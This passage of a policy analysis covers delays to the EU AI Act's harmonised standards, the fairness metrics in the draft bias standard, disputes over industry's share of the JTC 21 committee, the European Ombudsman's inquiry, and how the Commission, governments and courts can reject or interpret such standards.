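The cybersecurity rules for radio equipment, such as routers, baby monitors and smart toys, are a closer match because the requirements were new and the deadline moved. Smith explains that until the Commission cited the EN 18031 series, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive assessment by a notified body. The Commission cited the standards six months before the postponed start date, but with restrictions. For instance, the standards allowed some products to let the user go without a password, but the Commission withheld the presumption of conformity from products that did so. Further restrictions applied to toys and to equipment that handles money.

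The Commission could treat the bias standard in the same way. If the standard let a provider choose which groups to leave out of its tests, the Commission could cite the rest of the standard and withhold the presumption of conformity for that choice. The consequences for companies would be milder than in the radio sector, where a manufacturer that let users go without a password needed a notified body. A credit-scoring company would still assess itself.

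In construction, old standards are hard to replace. Manufacturers must use the harmonised standard for their product if one exists, and the Commission has cited few new ones since a 2016 court ruling increased its responsibility for checking them. Smith reports that the cement standard, EN 197-1, has been under revision for over a decade. In 2021 CEN published a separate standard for some newer cements that use less clinker, the ingredient responsible for most of cement's carbon emissions, but that standard is not harmonised.

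The fast track for AI standards could lead to delays like those in the cement case. CEN and CENELEC have promised to take up leftover comments in the next version of each standard, but that version also has to get through the committee, the vote and the Commission. If that took as long as it has for cement, providers could spend ten years using a bias test that the experts had criticised from the start. The test would also become outdated sooner than a cement standard, because AI methods change much faster.

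Standards are also arriving late for the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for connected products and software. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first one to 18 November 2026. Most of the Act's duties apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI rules for hiring and lending, so some software companies will be preparing for both at once.

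### Which causes are specific to fairness?

Most of the delay comes from problems that would have affected any large set of AI standards. One is the number of people who have to agree. According to Kilian and colleagues, JTC 21 had more than 300 experts from over 20 member states in early 2025, and over 1,000 more people were involved through national committees. Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, calls it the largest and most inclusive committee that anyone in the standards community has seen, and describes heated arguments about its working methods and rules for participation.

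The vote on prEN 18286 shows that agreement is hard even without a dispute over fairness. The national bodies rejected the draft, which covers company procedures, although the working group had backed it unanimously. Experts who meet every week can agree on a compromise that their colleagues at home have never discussed and do not like.

A shortage of labour is another general problem. CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts, who work on the standards for their employers or in their own time. Kilian and colleagues counted about 35 pieces of work linked to the request. Smith considers such high counts misleading because many of these documents will not give a presumption of conformity, but experts still have to write them. The technical boards implicitly recognised the shortage when they banned unrelated new projects and asked people already active to finish the late drafts.

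The Commission's checks also take time. The bias and dataset drafts were due at the Commission in mid-June 2026, and in July their enquiry was still two months away. But much of this time may be recovered later. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said that following the drafting closely helps it find problems early that would otherwise lead to rejection. Problems found late were common, it said, when it relied on outside consultants. The final assessment and citation of EN 18286 took only three months, which suggests that early checks can work.

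Disagreement over values is the cause of delay most specific to fairness. It is also the hardest to measure, because the committee's discussions are confidential. The best evidence is that the bias draft fell behind the quality management draft. In early 2025, the committee expected to vote on bias eight weeks before quality management. The quality management standard passed slightly ahead of its forecast, despite the failed enquiry, and by then the bias draft had not started its enquiry.

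This fits the idea that bias was harder to agree on. But the same working group wrote both the bias and dataset drafts, and a shortage of people in that group, or the need to keep the two texts consistent, could also explain the whole delay. The dataset draft fell behind by about as much as the bias draft, even though much of it concerns less controversial matters, such as whether records are complete and correct.

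Missing technical knowledge is partly a general cause of delay and partly specific to fairness. Smith notes that the Commission wants standards in areas where no state of the art exists, and Bisconti and Galisai list immature evaluation methods among the reasons AI is harder to standardise than other products. Robustness and cybersecurity have this problem too. Research could eventually show which attacks on a model a given test detects, but it cannot settle how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

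More money and more experts would therefore speed up most of the work, including the parts of the bias standard on record-keeping, sample sizes and reporting. They would do less to speed up work on a numerical limit on differences between groups. The drafters seem to have avoided that problem by leaving such limits out. This has probably saved time, but providers and authorities will have to argue about the limits later.

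### What waiting costs companies

Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI in Europe, including the language model company Mistral and the defence company Helsing. The organisations had between 5 and 4,000 employees and worked in fields such as healthcare, finance, manufacturing and legal services. Under the timetable at the time, companies would have had 6 to 8 months to adapt after the standards were published and before the rules took effect in August 2026. Most interviewees thought this impractical. They estimated that adapting to a single standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, typically takes 12 months even with outside help. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the research, gives a range of 6 to 12 months.

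The companies expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10 to 20% of the founders' or managers' time. That is a lot for a startup with fewer than 20 employees. One medical technology company put its certification costs above €200,000, and legal technology companies reported €200,000 to €300,000 a year.

These figures are for complying with the Act, and companies will have to pay most of that even if every standard arrives on time. The delay adds further costs. A company that starts early pays its specialists for longer and may have to redo their work. For example, a vendor that hired a compliance team at €100,000 a year in August 2026 would spend about €133,000 before the rules apply in December 2027. If the final bias standard then required tests for combinations such as age and sex, and the vendor had tested each separately, it would have to collect more data and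 start again. A company that waits for the standards avoids the risk of redoing work but may run out of time to comply.

The interviews suggest that companies have prepared differently. Some growing startups had been preparing since mid-2023. Younger ones struggled to plan at all without clear dates and guidance. Several healthcare companies were more confident because they already had the records and procedures that medical device law requires. Bias testing was one of the areas where companies were least sure what evidence authorities would accept. One manufacturer could document how it had developed its system but did not know which methods it could use to validate the system's performance.

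The sample is small, and the companies had an interest in a later deadline, as did the researchers' organisations to some extent. Kilian runs an AI testing company, where Ebel also works, and sits on the board of the German AI Association. Jäck works for a policy institute linked to the investment firm General Catalyst. Some interviewees were defence companies, which the AI Act mostly excludes. The figures are useful as examples of what companies expect to pay, but not as an average for the industry.

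The interviews also leave out how the delay affects everyone else. If a CV ranker wrongly gives older women low scores, a sixteen-month delay means that for sixteen more months its provider has no duty under the Act to look for the problem. Equality law still protects those women, but equality bodies have less evidence in the meantime.

### Fixed dates or dates tied to the standards?

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. It would have tied the start of the high-risk rules to the Commission's confirmation that standards or other compliance tools were available (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). The rules would have applied 6 months after that confirmation for hiring, lending and the other listed uses, and 12 months after for AI in regulated products. If the tools were still not ready, the rules would have applied anyway, on 2 December 2027 for the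 listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Parliament and the Council dropped the link and made those two latest possible dates fixed. They adopted the regulation on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for hiring and lending would have started. In the preamble, they say that the late standards made compliance more burdensome than expected. They also say that member states were slow to set up the authorities that supervise the rules, so the standards were not the only reason for the postponement.

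The argument for the link is that companies should not have to meet a vague requirement before they know how to. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, and the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, supported the link for this reason. Two telecommunications associations wanted 12 months between the standards and the rules, about as long as the companies in the interviews said they needed. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, instead asked for a simple 24-month extension in its paper *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*.

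CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, preferred the fixed dates that legislators eventually chose. With a fixed date, a company can hire people, plan tests and sign contracts without guessing when the Commission will make an announcement. If the Commission had made that announcement in December 2026, for example, a hiring software company would have had until June 2027 to comply, while waiting until spring would have moved the deadline to autumn.

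Linking the duties to the standards also gives companies a reason to delay. Companies help to write the standards, and under the Commission's proposal, a late standard could have postponed their duties. A vendor that did not want to report its error rates by group could have asked for another round of comments, and nobody could have told whether it wanted to improve the text or gain time. There is no evidence that anyone has deliberately slowed down the bias standard, and the proposal's latest possible dates would have limited the benefit of doing so. But it is still a bad idea to give regulated companies partial control over when regulation starts.

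Fixed dates reverse this incentive, because a late standard leaves companies less time to prepare. But they work only if companies believe the dates will hold. The EU has already postponed the rules once because standards were late, so a company could reasonably hope it will do so again. The preamble says the Commission should have standards, guidance or other support ready "in due time", but a preamble is not binding, and legislators attached no consequence to another delay. If standards are still missing, the Commission can issue common specifications, which would make a second postponement harder to justify.

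The link was also a problem because the Commission would have had to decide when enough tools were available. If it had insisted on every standard, a dispute over cybersecurity could have delayed the duty to look for bias. But if it had accepted guidelines as a substitute, that duty could have begun without a bias standard. A separate start date for each requirement would have solved this, but providers would then have had to assess the same product again each time a new duty applied.

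In practice, the choice between the two designs may make little difference to hiring and lending software. Under the Commission's proposal, the rules could have started before 2 December 2027 only if the Commission had confirmed before 2 June 2027 that the tools were ready. The bias and dataset standards were still in draft in late 2026, so it would have been difficult to confirm this by relying on standards alone.

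People also disagree about whether the postponement was justified. The consumer organisation BEUC objected to it, and NGOs and members of the public questioned the need for it in the Commission's consultation. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical, so it had no comparable estimate of the harm to job applicants or borrowers. That harm may also outlast the delay, because the exemption for systems already on the market now runs to the new date, which gives a vendor worried about its bias results sixteen more months to launch.

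Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Omnibus from the opposite direction. She thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has "only bought (itself) more time" without fixing that. Her objection is strongest for requirements whose meaning is in dispute, because extra time helps an understaffed committee but does not settle what "appropriate measures" against bias are.

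The extra time may also be too short. EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. If the bias draft started its enquiry in November 2026 and moved at the same speed, the Commission would cite it in about November 2027, only weeks before the rules apply. If the draft passed its first vote and skipped the formal vote, the Commission could cite it in early summer 2027. Companies would then have about six months to put it into practice. Under the old timetable, they had told Kilian and colleagues that roughly this much time was too little.

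## Who decides what counts as fair inside a standards committee?

Experts from national standards bodies write the AI Act's standards, and the national bodies then vote on the finished text. Consumer organisations and trade unions can argue for changes but cannot vote on adopting a standard. The meetings are confidential, so outsiders cannot see who proposed or opposed a fairness metric. Two counts of the members of the committee, JTC 21, differ on whether industry has a majority. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration in the Commission's supervision of the process, but asked the Commission to push for more openness.

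### How experts and national bodies decide

To help write a European standard, an expert normally joins a committee at a national standards body such as DIN or AFNOR. Some of these bodies charge for a place. The national committee can then nominate the expert to one of JTC 21's working groups. One group writes the standards on bias and datasets, and another writes those on risk and quality management.

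Experts in a working group give their own views rather than their country's, and they normally settle the wording by consensus. Standards bodies define consensus as general agreement, with "the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important group. It does not require unanimity. If a lone consumer expert keeps objecting to a metric, the convenor, who leads the working group, has to judge whether the objection is substantial and whether the group behind it is important enough to hold up the draft.

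Each draft also has an editor, who proposes an answer to every comment. Experts who dislike an answer can ask for reconsideration, and the group discusses those requests. The timetable can be tight. According to ETUC, the group working on accuracy and robustness accepted requests until 27 January 2026 and went through them in meetings on 28 and 30 January.

Most comments never get a discussion of their own. The quality management draft received 1,288, and even a five-day meeting of eight-hour days would have allowed less than two minutes for each. An expert who wants to overturn the editor's answer therefore has to spot it among hundreds, write a request in time and defend it at the meeting. A company that pays someone to follow the draft can do this more easily than a charity that relies on a volunteer.

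When the working group finishes a draft, the national standards bodies that make up CEN and CENELEC vote on it, each after consulting its own committee. The draft has to pass both a count of members, in which Malta and Germany have equal weight, and a count by population, in which Malta has almost none. A few large countries can therefore block a draft that most members support.

The national bodies vote on the whole text. A body that supports a bias standard except for how much difference it allows between groups can comment on that point, but it must also decide whether the objection justifies voting against the standard.

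National voting can also leave a minority with no votes, even if it exists in every country. Suppose consumer groups and unions make up a fifth of each national committee, and all of them want lenders to report false positive rates. If nobody else agrees, they may lose the argument in every committee, and every national vote could go against them.

The 2012 standardisation Regulation provides for four kinds of organisation to represent such groups at European level. ANEC does this for consumers, ETUC for trade unions, SBS for small businesses and ECOS for environmental groups. All four follow JTC 21's work and can attend meetings, comment on drafts and lead working groups, but like the Commission's observers they cannot vote.

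### Where values enter the text

Suppose the editor of the bias standard writes a clause that requires credit-scoring providers to report false negative rates for each group. False negatives are missed defaulters, the errors that matter most to lenders. A consumer expert also asks for false positive rates, on behalf of the reliable borrowers whom the model turns away. A bank's expert objects, correctly, that lenders cannot measure these rates from their own decisions. The editor suggests that providers "shall" report false negatives and "should" report false positives. Both experts accept this, so the group has a consensus.

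The provider in the earlier example could meet every requirement in this standard without reporting the gap in false positive rates between groups A and B. Someone who bought the published standard would find a "should" in one clause and no sign that anyone had argued about it.

The choice of tolerance also affects how many people a bank can wrongly refuse before it must investigate. Group A had 500 reliable borrowers, so each percentage point in its false positive rate represents five people wrongly refused. If the standard required an investigation at a gap of ten points instead of five, the bank could wrongly refuse 25 more people from group A before it had to investigate. Statisticians can calculate how many applicants a test needs to detect a five-point gap reliably, but they cannot calculate whether sparing lenders some false alarms is worth wrongly refusing those 25 people.

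Committee members may disagree about which groups a fairness test should cover. A small vendor might want to test only for sex and age, since its customers already hold that data, while an equality body would want ethnicity too. If they compromise on "ethnicity, where data is available", a provider can avoid the ethnicity test by not collecting the data.

A committee that works by consensus is likely to let each provider set and justify its own limit. Lenders and consumer groups can object to a specific limit, such as five points, but hardly anyone will hold up a draft over a clause that leaves the choice to the provider.

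### Does industry have a majority?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, tried to find out who sits on JTC 21 and put its results to the European Commission. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission acknowledged that industry was still in the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It had no official figures.

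Two months later, the committee's own task group on inclusiveness sent members and observers a questionnaire. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission cited the results as evidence that industry was not in the majority.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2025 | Spring 2025 |
| Method | Outside researchers identified participants | Participants answered a questionnaire |
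| Coverage | 143 people | 146 of 195 eligible people |
| Result | Companies and consultancies more than half, academia 16%, civil society 9% | Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents more than half, according to the Commission |

Both counts are incomplete. The Commission said in January 2025 that the committee had more than 200 registered experts. Suppose it had exactly 200, and that "more than half" of the 143 experts the campaigners counted means 72 people. The industry share would then be between 36% (72/200), if none of the 57 missing experts worked for companies or consultancies, and about 65% (129/200), if all of them did.

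The survey has the same problem in reverse. A bare majority of the 146 respondents is 74 people, and another 49 eligible people did not answer. If the four non-industry categories had 74 respondents, they could make up anywhere from 38% to 63% of all 195 eligible people, depending on who the other 49 were. The extremes are unlikely, but the majority would disappear if just 26 of the 49 were company employees. ETUC, whose representative chairs the task group, accepts that the survey may not be representative.

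The two counts also use different categories. The campaigners counted consultants with companies, whereas the Commission's summary of the survey mentions "independents". A self-employed consultant who advises AI vendors could be counted as industry in one and as part of the non-industry majority in the other. If the majorities were narrow, a few such people could explain the whole disagreement.

The survey can draw on what experts know about their own work, but it depends on how they choose to describe it. The outside count avoids that problem, but its researchers had no public list of members to start from. Its most useful figure may be civil society's nine per cent of the 143 people counted, which is about 13 people to cover several working groups and a long list of drafts. Neither count is enough to say confidently which side has a majority of the seats.

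A majority of seats would not show who has the most influence either. SBS leads the working group on risk and quality management, and an academic leads the one on bias. Microsoft's Dublin office hosted a plenary meeting in February 2024, which worried the campaigners, but the University of Bath hosted the next one. For the bias standard, it matters most who regularly attends the group that writes it, and neither majority figure covers that group alone. The figures also leave out the national committees, which decide how their countries vote.

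### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their clients, give access to minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September with a letter titled *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their employers.

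In its January response, the Commission said it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce "or the way in which they produce it". Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with recent court rulings that give the Commission a central role in the system.

In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it has a central role before, during and after the drafting. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on the committee, and its request for the AI standards requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months, including on how they involve small firms and societal groups.

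The Commission conceded much less on openness. CEN and CENELEC keep working papers confidential, and their code of conduct restricts what participants can reveal about who else was involved. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, so publishing the membership list would not settle the argument about industry's share.

The Commission also argued that it must refuse requests for minutes and preparatory papers because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It pointed out that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. By then, however, the working group has chosen its metrics, and commenters see the result without the arguments for and against it. In its earlier response, the Commission had suggested that interested people join through their national body. A journalist who did so could read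 the minutes but would not be allowed to publish them.

Corporate Europe Observatory had proposed applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups to standards committees. The Commission rejected the idea because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that build AI systems. This is a good reason not to copy all the rules, but it is not a reason to reject the more modest request for disclosure, since experts could name their employers and consultants could name their clients without anyone having to leave the committee.

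In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, thanked the Commission for its detailed answers but said important issues about openness remained. The courts had decided that the public may see finished standards of this kind, but not whether the same public interest covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Anjinho asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness during drafting.

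In her decision of 25 November, Anjinho found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she reached this conclusion because the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of their standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies work more openly, and suggested ways to do so. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced this request two days later.

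Suggestions of this kind are not binding, and they are addressed to the Commission, while CEN and CENELEC hold the minutes and the membership list. The Commission still has some leverage because it funds part of the system and writes the requests for standards. It could, for example, extend the six-monthly reports to cover the interests represented in each working group.

The Commission's October 2026 proposal for a new standardisation Regulation may also help. According to Adach, it includes new transparency and inclusivity requirements, and EUbusiness reports that it aims to give smaller companies more representation. But small companies also build and sell AI systems, so giving them more seats would not necessarily help the people those systems assess. And unless Parliament and the Council agree quickly, the Regulation will come too late to affect the bias standard.

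### The objection that standards bodies lack legitimacy

More openness would show how the committee makes its choices, but some critics think it should not be making them at all. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued this in 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, they expected much of the real rule-making to happen in private standards bodies, which had little experience of fundamental rights and gave consumer groups and unions no vote. The argument has four premises:

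1. The Act leaves open questions of value, such as how much bias is acceptable.
2. Harmonised standards answer some of these questions, and their answers have legal effect.
3. Decisions that affect people's fundamental rights should come from institutions that answer to those people.
4. CEN and CENELEC do not answer to them in this way.

It follows that CEN and CENELEC lack the authority to decide what counts as fair.

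The wording of Articles 9 and 10 supports the first premise. The second is true only to the extent that a standard answers the question. If it tells providers to calculate and report a false positive rate, the committee has decided what they must measure but not what rate is acceptable. The legal effect also varies. Companies can choose not to follow a standard, although Anjinho's opening letter points out that in practice it can be the only way to demonstrate compliance. Providers of hiring and lending systems have more freedom because they assess themselves with or without a standard.

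People can reasonably dispute the third premise, at least in its simplest form. The EU leaves many important decisions to unelected institutions, including courts and the European Central Bank. But those institutions have a mandate in the treaties and publish reasons for their decisions, while a working group that drops a metric does not have to tell the public why.

Supporters of the system can also question the fourth premise, because governments recognise the national standards bodies and public authorities can join their committees. This gives citizens an indirect link to the vote, but a weak one, since hardly any voters know who decides their national body's position on a bias test.

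Davis and Schmidt describe critics' view that standards bodies face a dilemma. The bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to settle value questions themselves, but if they wait for people with opposing interests to agree, they may wait indefinitely, because researchers have not settled how best to detect and reduce bias.

In 2024, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a way around this problem, which they call ethical disclosure by default. Standards would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, and leave the ethical judgement to people closer to where the system is used. The committee would have less to decide, but it would still have to choose which figures providers publish. The approach would also depend on those people having the time, knowledge and power to act on the figures, and a rejected loan applicant usually has none of these.

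### How well do the replies work?

Defenders of the system often start with expertise. Davis and Schmidt, although critical, see clear benefits in letting standards bodies handle technical detail in a fast-moving field, and the Commission likewise says the work needs technical specialists and people from industry. Expertise is a good reason to let these bodies decide how large a sample should be or how to estimate missing data, which most members of parliament would do badly. But expertise in statistics gives nobody special authority to set the tolerance in the lending example, which determines how many reliable borrowers a bank may refuse.

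A second reply is that participation is much wider than usual. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. The children's rights group 5Rights, the equality bodies' network Equinet and the non-profit Algorithm Audit also take part. In January 2025, the Commission said there were clearly more experts from civil society, particularly in law and fundamental rights, than in work on other product safety laws.

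The EU also pays for some of this. The European Commission's annual grants for standards work in all fields average €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS, €366,000 for ETUC and €1.65 million for SBS. The Commission's own evaluation found that this funding mostly covers the organisations' costs, but that they still struggle with the length of the process, the expense of taking part and the way the standards bodies are run. ECOS seems to follow the AI work mainly from a distance.

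Wider participation makes it more likely that someone will notice a bad clause. In the lending example, nobody would have asked for false positive rates without it. But the consumer expert still had to accept "should", partly because a consumer organisation cannot vote against a standard and can only try to persuade national bodies to do so.

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, which advises EU institutions and member states, signed a cooperation agreement with CEN and CENELEC in January 2026. This partly answers the complaint that standards bodies know little about rights. The Agency can offer relevant evidence, such as a report on high-risk AI that it presented with ANEC in February. ETUC says the report draws on interviews with providers and deployers in areas including employment, education and public benefits. But the agreement came after the working groups had spent years on their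 drafts, and it cannot give the Agency a vote.

The last reply is that the elected legislators, Parliament and the Council, could have specified a fairness metric or a maximum difference between groups, but chose the phrase "appropriate measures" instead. If the committee isn't more precise, each provider has to interpret that phrase for its own product, at least until an authority or a court intervenes. Davis and Schmidt similarly say that relying on standards bodies is easy to criticise but hard to improve on within the system the EU has chosen.

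This reply is better than the others because it compares the committee with what would happen without it. A provider that chooses a metric alone does not have to listen to consumer experts, invite comments or win a vote, so a committee that chooses for the whole market is at least somewhat more legitimate. But the committee loses this advantage if its standard lets each provider set its own limit. If the Commission then cited that standard as covering Article 10, the provider would decide what is fair and the authorities would have to prove it wrong.

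## Who can reject or replace a standard that gets fairness wrong?

The Commission can refuse to cite a weak bias standard, or cite it with restrictions, but cannot rewrite it. It can also write its own rules, known as common specifications, but the AI Act makes this easier before the Commission has cited a standard than afterwards. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard, but the Commission decides what happens next. A person rejected by a biased system has no easy way to challenge the standard behind it, and would probably have to go through a national authority and then a national court.

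### What the Commission can refuse

The best chance to stop a bad standard comes before citation. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission said it would assess whether each AI standard guarantees the level of protection the Act requires and does what the request asked for. But it said it was "not empowered to interfere in the drafting of the standards on substance".

That line is hard to draw when a standard covers fairness. Suppose the bias standard makes credit-scoring companies report false negative rates for each group, but not false positive rates. An official who objects that the standard ought to protect reliable borrowers is arguably choosing a metric, which is the committee's job. But the official could instead object that a company might follow every clause and never find a bias that Article 10 tells it to look for. That is a legal judgement, which the Commission has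 to make before it cites the standard.

Officials could support such a judgement with counterexamples, like the model that deducts points from every woman because of her sex but still approves equal shares of women and men. If that model would pass every test in the standard, the standard does not properly cover the duty to look for biases likely to lead to prohibited discrimination. The Commission would only have to say that the standard contains no test that detects the model's bias, without specifying which test should be added.

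Counterexamples are much less useful against a lenient limit. If the standard allowed a ten-point gap in false positive rates, no example could prove that five points was the right number, because Article 10 requires only "appropriate measures". The Commission could reject an absurd limit, but if it insisted on five points instead of ten, it would mostly be replacing the committee's opinion with its own.

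The interim review of February 2025 only partly indicates how strict the Commission will be. Staff from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, commented on all the drafts. According to the Commission, the review showed the committee's experts what was missing and gave officials practice for the final assessment. The Commission did not list the choice of fairness metrics among the main problems it reported, and the bias text was still at a very early stage.

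The Commission can use a refusal to exclude parts of a standard, but not to add requirements. If a clause let companies leave ethnicity out of their tests, the Commission could exclude that clause from the citation, but companies would again have to interpret for themselves what Article 10 requires on ethnicity.

Time pressure also makes a standard harder to reject. If the finished bias standard arrives in mid-2027 and the Commission rejects it, companies will probably have no bias standard when the rules start to apply that December. The rules have already been postponed once, so officials may prefer a mediocre standard to leaving companies without one again.

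### Formal objections by governments and Parliament

Under Article 11 of the 2012 standardisation Regulation, a member state or the European Parliament can object if it thinks a harmonised standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it aims to cover. It must explain why in detail. The Commission then consults experts and decides whether to cite the standard. If it has already cited the standard, it decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation, and a committee of national representatives also votes on the decision.

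One successful objection concerned EN 353-1:2002, a standard for fall arresters, which slide along a fixed rail beside a ladder and lock if the climber falls. The objection was that the standard's tests did not cover some foreseeable kinds of fall, such as falling backwards. The Commission withdrew the citation in March 2010, and CEN published a revised standard in 2014.

An engineer can demonstrate that kind of fault by dropping a dummy backwards. A government could demonstrate a fault in a bias standard by building a credit model that passes all the tests and still gives unjustifiably low scores to part-time workers. If it simply considered a limit too generous, it could argue for a stricter one but would have no comparable demonstration.

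Germany had less success when it objected that EN 14904, the harmonised standard for sports floors, did not include methods for assessing emissions of dangerous substances. The Commission kept the citation in 2017, and the Court of Justice dismissed Germany's case in 2020. Construction law has its own rules on standards, so the result may not apply to AI. But an incomplete bias standard could survive an objection because the presumption extends only to what the standard covers. A government would probably do better to argue that Annex ZA overstates what the standard covers than to complain that the committee left something out.

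### Did the EU delegate too much discretion?

A more basic objection is that the EU should never have given this decision to a private body. This objection goes back to a 1958 judgment. The High Authority, which ran the European Coal and Steel Community, had let two private bodies in Brussels operate a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy to even out the price of scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged a demand for payment and won.

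The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers if it could strictly review their use against objective criteria. It could not delegate discretion so wide that it amounted to making policy, because that would shift responsibility to people the treaty had not chosen. The Court applied this limit less strictly in 2014, when it let the EU's securities regulator ban short selling in emergencies. But that regulator is a public agency, and the legislation closely defined when it could act.

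The Court has not struck down a harmonised standard for unlawful delegation. Medzmariashvili’s *Opening the ECJ’s Door to Harmonised European Standards* discusses whether rule-making can lawfully be delegated to the standards bodies. The usual defence is that nothing has really been delegated, since companies need not follow a standard and the Commission decides whether it gains legal effect.

That defence is fairly convincing for toys. The Commission can judge a test for small parts against the aim of preventing choking, and accident data gives it an objective criterion. If a committee set a five-point limit for credit models, the Commission would have only the word "appropriate" to judge it against. The Commission also insists that it may not interfere in technical content, which weakens the defence further, because the defence depends on the Commission keeping control of the important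 choices.

A standard that only specifies what companies should measure and report is much safer under *Meroni* than one that sets limits on bias. This gives a cautious committee another reason to leave out limits. The provider then decides how much bias is acceptable, and *Meroni* doesn't prevent this, because the Act itself requires providers to manage their own risks.

### What did *James Elliott* decide?

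*James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when the floors and ceilings of a Dublin youth centre cracked because the crushed stone under the floors contained pyrite. The builder, James Elliott, spent €1.5 million on repairs and sued the supplier. An Irish court found that the stone did not meet a harmonised standard, particularly in its sulphur content. On appeal, Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret that standard, given that a private body had written it.

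The Court held that it could, because a cited harmonised standard "forms part of EU law". The standard determines whether a product gets the presumption of conformity, and so whether it can circulate freely. Manufacturers could prove compliance in other ways, but this did not change the Court's conclusion. The Court also relied on the Commission's control over the process, from the request for a standard to its publication in the Official Journal.

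The power to interpret could matter when a bias standard is vague. If a standard required companies to test for ethnic bias "where data is available", a national court could ask the Court of Justice what that meant. The Court might answer that a company cannot avoid the test by choosing not to collect the data, and that answer would apply throughout the EU. This could clarify an ambiguous clause without a new vote, but it would not strengthen a clause that was clear but too weak.

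The Court also held that the Irish courts did not have to apply the presumption in a contract dispute, because it exists to let products circulate. They did not have to limit themselves to the standard's test methods either. By the same reasoning, a court hearing a discrimination claim against a bank should be free to consider false positive rates even if the bias standard uses only false negative rates.

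Governments have less freedom. The Court, citing an earlier case against Germany, repeated that member states may not impose extra requirements on construction products that meet the harmonised standards. The AI Act also harmonises the rules, so a government that found the bias standard too weak could not simply order credit-scoring companies to follow a stricter one. It would have more freedom over AI used in the workplace, where the Act allows national laws that give workers more protection.

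*James Elliott* left open whether the Court could declare a standard invalid. Van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin (2017), in *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction*, took the judgment as a warning that the Court would become more active in assessing the legality of standards as well as their meaning. They add that Parliament called for more control and accountability in July 2017. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) reads the judgment much more narrowly and holds that "part of Union law" refers only to the Court's power to answer questions from national courts.

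In 2024 the Court used the same idea to decide a case about public access to documents, which is hard to reconcile with the narrow reading. The Commission also took the earlier judgment seriously, telling the Ombudsman that it had since revised its template for requests, written guidance for officials who check standards, and moved citations from the information series of the Official Journal to the legislation series. EN 18286 therefore has its legal effect through a formal Commission decision, which gives anyone who wants to sue a clearer act to challenge.

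### Access to the text

In the 2024 case, two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, mainly on toys. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which partly fund their work by selling standards. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, upheld the refusal in 2021. The Court of Justice overturned it in March 2024, holding that people must be able to read standards that form part of EU law.

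The law professor Michael Veale told Fortuna, in *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc’s standards bodies' funding*, that the court's ruling in practice requires the Commission to release a cited standard to anyone who requests it. He said that buying all the standards a law refers to could cost hundreds of euros. In *Is it really all about the money*, Kanevskaia calls the ruling a landmark.

But the ruling concerned access, and it did not settle who owns the text of a standard or who is responsible if it is wrong. Kanevskaia told Fortuna it was still unclear whether the ruling would affect the liability of the Commission and the standards bodies for technical content. Veale pointed out that standards involving fundamental rights would still be written in private.

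The Commission takes the same view of the ruling's limits. It told the Ombudsman that the duty to disclose a standard begins only when the standard is cited, because an uncited standard has no legal effect. The quality management standard is therefore open to requests, but the bias draft is not. A consumer group that cannot afford to buy the draft will be able to read the final text for free only after the committee has finished it and the Commission has approved it.

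Even then, a reader may need other documents. In December 2024, ISO and the IEC, the two main international standards bodies, sued the Commission. They argue that the Commission should have consulted them and that it did not assess whether the public interest in disclosure also applies to international standards (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-631/24*, 2025). The case could matter for AI because a European bias standard may take definitions or methods from an ISO text. If their argument succeeds, people might be able to read the European standard for free but have to pay for the ISO text that explains how to test for bias.

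### When the official test is weak

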